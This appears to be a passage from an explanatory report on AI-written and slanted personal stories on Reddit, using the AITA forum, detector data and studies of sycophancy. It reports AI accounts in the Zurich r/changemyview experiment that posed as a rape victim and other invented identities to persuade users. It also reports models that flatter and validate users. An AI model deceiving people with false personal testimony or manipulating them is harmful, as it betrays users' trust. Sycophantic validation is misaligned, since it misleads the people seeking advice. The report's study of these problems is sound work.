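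The most useful recent figures come from Pangram, another detection company, which analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had seen between April and June 2026. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, 4.4% of the Reddit texts were AI-generated, with a share of 11.6% for posts that start a thread and only about 2% for replies. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 13% of Reddit texts over 250 words were AI-generated, compared with 3% of shorter ones.

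AITA posts start threads and average 381 words, so more than a tenth of them could be AI-written if the forum resembles the rest of Reddit. It may differ, because AITA's moderators remove stories they are sure are fake, and Reddit as a whole includes forums where people promote products. The data also come from people who chose to install Pangram's detector. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive argues that these users see less AI text than most people because they are more likely to block those who post it. That is plausible, but they may also read different forums.

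### Where the 5% figure comes from

Gilbert (2026), a moderator of the forum r/AskHistorians, gives a much lower figure in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Gilbert writes that only around 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn.

The Reddit figure almost certainly comes from a live counter run by the detection company GPTZero. Gilbert links to the counter for an estimate of the whole internet, and it has shown 4.8% for Reddit and 39.5% for LinkedIn. The Wikipedia figure probably comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024), which examined only recently created pages, so the figure doesn't describe Wikipedia as a whole.

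The counter is weak evidence by itself. GPTZero divides the number of texts it flags by the number it scans, and presents the result as the AI share of "the internet". It doesn't explain how it chooses the texts, and it sells the tool that does the counting. Its projected date for a "100% AI" internet only extends current growth and isn't a serious forecast.

Even so, around 5% is a reasonable estimate for Reddit overall, because Pangram found 4.4% with a different detector. It is a poor estimate for AITA posts, though, because the rate is higher among posts than replies. Replies made up 72% of Pangram's Reddit sample, and people wrote nearly all of them, which lowered the overall figure.

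Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, reduced the problem of false positives by comparing average detector scores from before ChatGPT with those from 2024 and 2025, in both factual-advice forums and hobby forums. If a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI at a constant rate, the error cancels out. AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums, while comments showed no such difference. These figures don't measure the share of AITA posts written by AI, but researchers could use the same method to estimate how much that share has grown.

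No detector can reliably settle whether a particular post is AI-written. When Pew Research Center ran two of Pangram's detectors on the same web pages, they agreed in 96% of cases, but their agreement score after correcting for chance was only 0.61 out of 1. Readers' suspicions can be wrong too. Gilbert describes AskHistorians users accusing a famous historian of using AI, and says that people still learning English and people with disabilities often face such accusations. An AITA voter who dismisses every polished post as fake would ignore some real grievances.

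### Personal stories written to persuade

The best-known test of AI persuasion on a forum ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts.

According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. A model wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The table shows how often the replies earned a delta.

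| Condition | What the model used | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post and the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | – | 3% | 2–3% |

Some of the replies included invented life stories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The AI Incident Database quotes a comment in which the supposed victim gave his age at the time, the woman's age and how long ago it happened. Such details would be testimony in an honest comment, and readers couldn't know that these were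 invented.

The results are strong evidence that models could win deltas on this forum. The personalized replies did better than 98% of the forum's most successful users, so the models beat more than careless comments. The researchers dropped 583 posts that later disappeared, which could have biased the results. But even if none of those posts would have led to a delta, the models would still have succeeded about 6.6% of the time, more than twice the human rate, assuming the three groups were similar in size.

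The experiment can't show whether the invented stories made the comments more persuasive, because no condition compared the same argument with and without a false biography. The models may have succeeded through better reasoning, clearer writing or careful selection from 16 drafts. Information about the author added almost nothing. A delta is also easy to give, and nobody checked whether people still held their new opinion a week later. The posts were about opinions, so the results don't show how far an invented narrator could shift blame on AITA.

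An experiment on the stories could recruit volunteers, tell them that some texts might be false, and add a biography to a random half of the arguments. The volunteers might read more suspiciously than Reddit users, but the comparison would isolate the effect of the biography.

The main ethical objection is that the people on r/changemyview never agreed to take part. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says participants in a study must know about its risks, even low ones. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers also falsely told a model that users had given informed consent. According to the moderators' announcement in the AI Incident Database, the team switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics commission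 to personalized ones without first consulting the university.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. It defended publication at first, but later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

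The defence that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment is correct, but it doesn't explain why the accounts needed false identities. The team could have tested the persuasiveness of AI arguments without having an account pose as a rape victim, and the results would have been easier to interpret. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That method is less realistic, but it doesn't damage the forum. Gilbert, who also studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people.

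### The feedback loop

AI-written posts could affect later models. A model writes a post, a crowd votes on it, and a developer trains the next model on the thread. If crowds reward slanted stories, the next model may learn to slant its stories more.

A toy model shows when this would matter. Let a post's slant be the number of percentage points by which it lowers the share of readers who blame the narrator. Then

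next slant = (1 − *a*) × human slant + *a* × *k* × current slant,

where *a* is the share of posts that models write and *k* is the amplification, meaning how slanted a model's stories are compared with those it learned from. The slant settles when the next value equals the current one. Solving for that value gives

long-run slant = human slant × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *ak*),

as long as *ak* is below 1.

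In the earlier voting example, Nina's slanted post lowered the share of voters who blamed her from 55% to 45%, a slant of 10 points. In the table, 10 points is the human level and *k* is set at 1.5, an invented value.

| Share of AI-written posts | Long-run slant compared with the human level | Share of voters who would blame Nina |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times | 44.7% |
| 12% | 1.07 times | 44.3% |
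| 30% | 1.27 times | 42.3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 35% |

At the shares of model-written posts that detectors suggest today, the loop would hardly matter. At 50%, the slant would eventually double from the human level, reaching 1.25 times that level after one round and 1.44 times after two. If models wrote more than two-thirds of posts, the formula would have no stable value, and the slant would keep growing until something outside the formula limited it.

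These results depend heavily on *k*. AI-written posts have no effect on the slant if *k* is 1 and reduce it if *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5 and half of posts AI-written, the long-run slant would be two-thirds of the human level.

Raters' preference for affirming replies could teach a model to tell stories in the user's favour. But the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment produced more neutral essays, and AITA voters may punish narrators who defend themselves too hard.

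The formula also leaves out several factors. Developers train on far more than the latest AITA posts, and they can filter out text they suspect is AI-written. People may start to write like models, as La Cava and colleagues note, so the human slant could change too.

No study appears to have observed the whole loop. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research on related loops, in which models' outputs reinforce their own tendencies and make writing less diverse, but that research doesn't examine who gets blamed in a story. Crowds respond to AI text. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on r/relationship_advice scored higher than human ones in ten separate months, although the researchers didn't match the comments by topic.

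The community-aligned condition in the Zurich experiment came closest to one turn of the loop. The researchers trained a model on comments the forum had rewarded, and the forum then judged the model's own comments. The trained model earned deltas about half as often as the generic condition, so training on a crowd's rewards doesn't necessarily make a model better at winning them. But the generic condition used a mix of three models and the community-aligned one used only GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment also measured persuasion rather than slant, and the team didn't use the new deltas to train another model.

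To observe the loop on AITA, researchers would need to train several generations of models on the forum's threads and have each one write posts about events with known facts. Without those facts, if voters cleared more narrators every year, nobody could tell whether the stories had become more slanted or the narrators had behaved better.

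## Ways to correct for a slanted account

An account can mislead because it omits facts, because its wording is loaded, or because the person or model judging it is too loyal to the narrator. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, if Nina left the loan out of her post, a neutral rewrite of the post will leave it out too.

### Asking the other party

Readers of an AITA post usually can't ask the other person what happened, so they may try to imagine that person's perspective. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described various tests of understanding other people to 336 online workers. About two-thirds predicted that participants would do better if they imagined the other person's perspective.

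The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants tried to read emotions from faces or postures, spot fake smiles or detect lies. In the next nine, they mostly tried to predict the tastes and opinions of a partner or a stranger. Telling participants to adopt the other person's perspective made them less accurate in the first set, by 0.26 standard deviations, and didn't make them more accurate in the second.

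The last experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in their own words, so the predictors still had to guess the exact ratings.

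| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked about half the statements were more accurate only on that half. Everyone greatly overestimated their accuracy, and those who had asked were not significantly more confident than those who had only imagined. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, and that people mostly can't tell when they are using an effective one.

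People naturally predict an answer better after hearing it, but imagining a partner's opinions was no substitute, even though it left people just as confident. These partners also had no reason to hide their opinions, whereas Clara has a stake in the verdict. Asking her would reveal her reasons and the facts she considers important, but she might slant her account as much as Nina does.

The results are compatible with the experiment by Brenner and colleagues, in which thinking about the other side's arguments made students less biased, because those students already had all the facts. People cannot take into account a loan they have never heard of. Supplying the missing side does work, at least when people have no prior opinion, as in the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues.

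In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects both sides of an argument that a couple had by text message. The messages stay fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out the key moments and guesses what each person was thinking. Each partner privately corrects the guesses about themselves, and then those about the other person. When both have finished, they watch a cartoon of the argument together and see cards that compare what one of them felt with what the other had assumed.

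Ten couples tried the system on real arguments. One woman realized that she had taken "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, when her partner had meant a short pause. On a seven-point scale, participants' median confidence that they understood their partner's perspective rose from 4.17 to 5.33, and their empathic concern rose from 5.83 to 6.33. Their ratings of their own perspective-taking also rose, but not quite enough to be statistically significant.

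The study had no control group, so an hour of quiet reflection might have had the same effect. The rise in confidence is also weak evidence of better understanding, since confidence didn't track accuracy in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues. Participants left 69% of the model's guesses about their partner unchanged, but some participants may simply have trusted the model.

The method also needs two willing people, and some participants found it tedious or intrusive. Zhang and colleagues excluded relationships involving partner violence because sharing private thoughts could be dangerous. For the same reason, an adviser shouldn't insist on hearing from someone the narrator fears.

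### Getting more facts from the narrator

If nobody can ask Clara, an adviser can still ask Nina for more information. Samanta and colleagues tested how models' verdicts change as a narrator reveals more facts. In one condition, the models received an AITA story piece by piece, with only neutral acknowledgements in between. In the other, they discussed the same pieces with a simulated narrator. As the story unfolded, the researchers repeatedly measured the probability each model assigned to the narrator being at fault.

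The models judged the narrator more leniently when they were in conversation with the narrator. The difference was largest early on, when the story was mostly background. It shrank in larger models as the story revealed what people had done and what followed, while smaller models tended to keep favoring the narrator. By the end, conversation had made the models less accurate about narrators who were at fault and more accurate about those who weren't.

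This suggests that an adviser should collect the facts before comforting the narrator. The evidence is limited, though, because the simulated narrator also reworded the pieces. All the facts came from the original post, and "accurate" here means matching a crowd that had read only that post.

Models can also respond too strongly to new evidence. In another of the paper's tests, they watched a series of coin flips and estimated the chance of heads. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate after *h* heads in *t* flips is

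(*h* + 1) / (*t* + 2).

Six heads in eight flips should therefore give an estimate of 70%. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A model that learns about the loan could similarly shift its verdict too far against Nina.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that models ask follow-up questions, but warn that asking every time would make conversations worse. It makes sense to ask only when the answer could change the verdict, as it could with a question about Clara's ignored messages.

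### Rewriting the account neutrally

One way to correct for loaded wording is to rewrite the story in neutral language, usually in the third person, before anyone judges it. Cheng and colleagues tried third-person rewriting on the flipped-story test. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both narrators fell from 40% to 35%. It fell from 68% to 64% for a small Llama model and rose from 67% to 68% for a larger one. The paper's text describes an overall increase, which doesn't match these figures, but either way the rewriting did little to make the verdicts more consistent.

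The models' free-form replies changed far more. GPT-4o validated both narrators in 69% of pairs before the rewriting and 29% afterwards, and the larger Llama model's rate fell from 57% to 4%. Validation may have dropped because the story no longer seemed to be about the user. But rewriting did little to stop models from clearing both sides of blame.

Rewriting can also introduce its own slant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a third-person rewrite changed 27% of verdicts, although they also changed the question. A changed verdict alone can't show whether the rewrite removed a bias or added one. The rewriter may drop a fact, as GPT-4o often did when it flipped stories, or hide the narrator's stake in the verdict. Motives are especially hard to reword fairly. "Nina left because she didn't want to spoil the evening" states her claim as fact, while "Nina claims she didn't want to spoil the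 evening" sounds sceptical. "Nina says" is probably the fairest wording.

An adviser could have two people rewrite the story independently, check both versions against the original for lost facts, and ask the same question about each. If the verdicts differ, the case may be too close to judge confidently. This takes much more work than reading the post and can't recover anything Nina left out.

### Teaching readers about DARVO

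Readers can also learn to recognize a manipulative telling. Harsey and Freyd (2020) tested this in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, using a tactic where the accused denies the act, attacks the accuser and claims to be the real victim.

The first experiment measured how DARVO affects readers who haven't learned about it. The 316 students read in an introduction that one partner in a couple had been violent towards the other, and then read an account from each. When the violent partner used DARVO, students found the victim less believable and more responsible for the violence than when the violent partner took responsibility and showed remorse. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of DARVO, because a confession supports the victim's story. Students also found the violent partner less believable when that partner used DARVO.

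In the second experiment, 360 students read conflicting statements about an alleged sexual assault. Sophia described the assault, and Jacob responded with DARVO. Students who also read a general description of the tactic found Sophia more believable and less abusive than the other students did, and found Jacob less believable.

The lesson clearly affected the students, but the experiment can't show that it made them better judges. The researchers wrote Jacob as guilty and included no version in which he was innocent. An innocent man would also deny the assault, dispute Sophia's account and say that she had wronged him. The students may have learned to detect guilt, or they may just have become more suspicious of anyone who denies an accusation.

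How much a DARVO response should raise suspicion depends on how often innocent people respond the same way. Harsey and Freyd cite a survey of 138 students who had confronted someone about a wrong. Almost 72% said the person had used all three parts of DARVO. Suppose 72% of guilty people respond this way and a reader starts with a 50% probability of guilt. If 20% of innocent people also respond this way, seeing DARVO should raise the probability to 78%. If 60% do, it should raise the probability only to 55%. A better test of the lesson would include innocent people and count how often readers wrongly condemn them.

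### Making models less loyal to the user

The simplest way to make a model side with its user less often is to tell it to be less validating. Cheng and colleagues found that this instruction removed all support, even where support was appropriate. When they told the model to be less validating only when appropriate, it tended to apply the instruction to almost every reply or almost none. With this qualified instruction, GPT-4o validated both narrators in 97% of pairs, up from 69%, but accepted the framing of both in only 3%, down from 74%.

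Asking GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives made it less likely to accept the user's framing. Without this instruction, it accepted the framing 34 percentage points more often than people did on posts whose narrators the crowd had blamed. The instruction cut this gap to 16 points. But someone who asks about a painful subject may not want two opposing answers.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to give the preferred one. They marked the affirming reply as preferred when people had affirmed the user, and the other reply when people hadn't. Before training, when giving general advice, a small Llama model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did. After training, it validated them 12 points less often than people did.

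It is less clear that fine-tuning made the model's verdicts fairer. Three of the four fine-tuned versions mostly failed to answer YTA or NTA, which is the only reason they cleared both narrators in 10% of pairs or fewer. The fourth, which the researchers had trained to be more direct, cleared both in 75% of pairs, up from 68%, apparently because it had learned to tell both sides more plainly that they were right.

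Training on a particular value looks more promising. A version trained to value responsibility cleared both narrators in 23% of pairs, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because that version could answer only yes or no. Reasoning before answering may also help. Wang found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cleared both narrators in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for V3.

All these models are old, and developers have since tried to reduce sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it said it had worked to minimize the problem. GPT-5 cleared both narrators less often than most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested. But it also accepted users' doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", in about 95% of cases, the highest rate of all 11 models.

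A developer's claim also needs testing in the product people use, so Klem and Peters ran the flipped-story test in the apps as well as through developer access. Companies could publish how often their apps clear both narrators. They should also publish a measure of coldness, because of the trade-off Pulipaka and colleagues found.

### Repairing the datasets

AITA datasets usually contain only one party's account, so the most useful correction would be to collect an account from each party and have people who read both assign the label. Comparing their verdict with the verdicts of people who read only one account would show how far each account misled its readers.

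The flipped stories that GPT-4o wrote for the ELEPHANT benchmark are an easy substitute for real accounts from both sides, but a model can't supply facts that only the real Clara knows. Collecting real pairs of accounts would be slow, and both people would have to agree. Conflicts between people who no longer speak to each other would probably be underrepresented.

Lourie and colleagues kept the full split of votes in Scruples. Doing so takes almost no extra work and shows which cases divided readers, but it can't correct a mistake that the voters share.

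Benchmarks could also accept INFO as an answer, but a model could learn to choose it every time if it always earned the same reward. A better benchmark would answer the model's question, score its final verdict and subtract a small penalty for asking. In the earlier example, a voter who clears Nina without asking about messages from Clara is right 82% of the time. Asking and getting a truthful answer raises this to 86%, so the question is worth asking if the penalty is less than four percentage points. A question about the food would never be worth a penalty, because the answer wouldn't improve the verdict.

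### The wedding dinner from both sides

Asking both parties is the best supported of these remedies. Suppose Nina shows a friend the version of her post that leaves out the loan. Before giving an opinion, the friend asks why Clara brought up money, and Nina admits that she owed Clara $2,000 and had promised to repay it by June.

The friend then asks Clara for her account without showing her Nina's, so that Clara doesn't just answer Nina's points. Clara says she sent Nina messages about the money in July and August and got no reply. Each sister reads the other's account and marks anything she disputes. Nina agrees that she ignored the messages. If she had denied it, Clara could have shown them to the friend. Nobody can check the sisters' motives in the same way, so the friend's combined account attributes each motive to the sister who gave it:

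> Clara lent her sister Nina $2,000 in March, and Nina promised to pay it back by June. Clara messaged her about the money in July and August, but Nina didn't reply. Nina says she was too ashamed. By Clara's wedding in September, Nina had paid back nothing. At the wedding dinner, Clara asked her about the money in front of the other guests at their table. Clara says she didn't think about how it would sound. They argued for several minutes, and Nina went home before the speeches. Nina says she didn't want to spoil the rest of Clara's evening. Clara stayed until the dinner ended, though she says she wanted to leave too. The sisters have not spoken since.

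Many readers of Nina's original post would have blamed Clara alone. On the combined account, ESH ("everyone sucks here") seems the fairest verdict. Nina broke her promise and ignored two messages, and Clara embarrassed her in front of guests when she could have waited until after the wedding. Some readers would still blame only Nina, because they think a person who ignores private messages can't complain about a public question. More facts might not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much public embarrassment matters.
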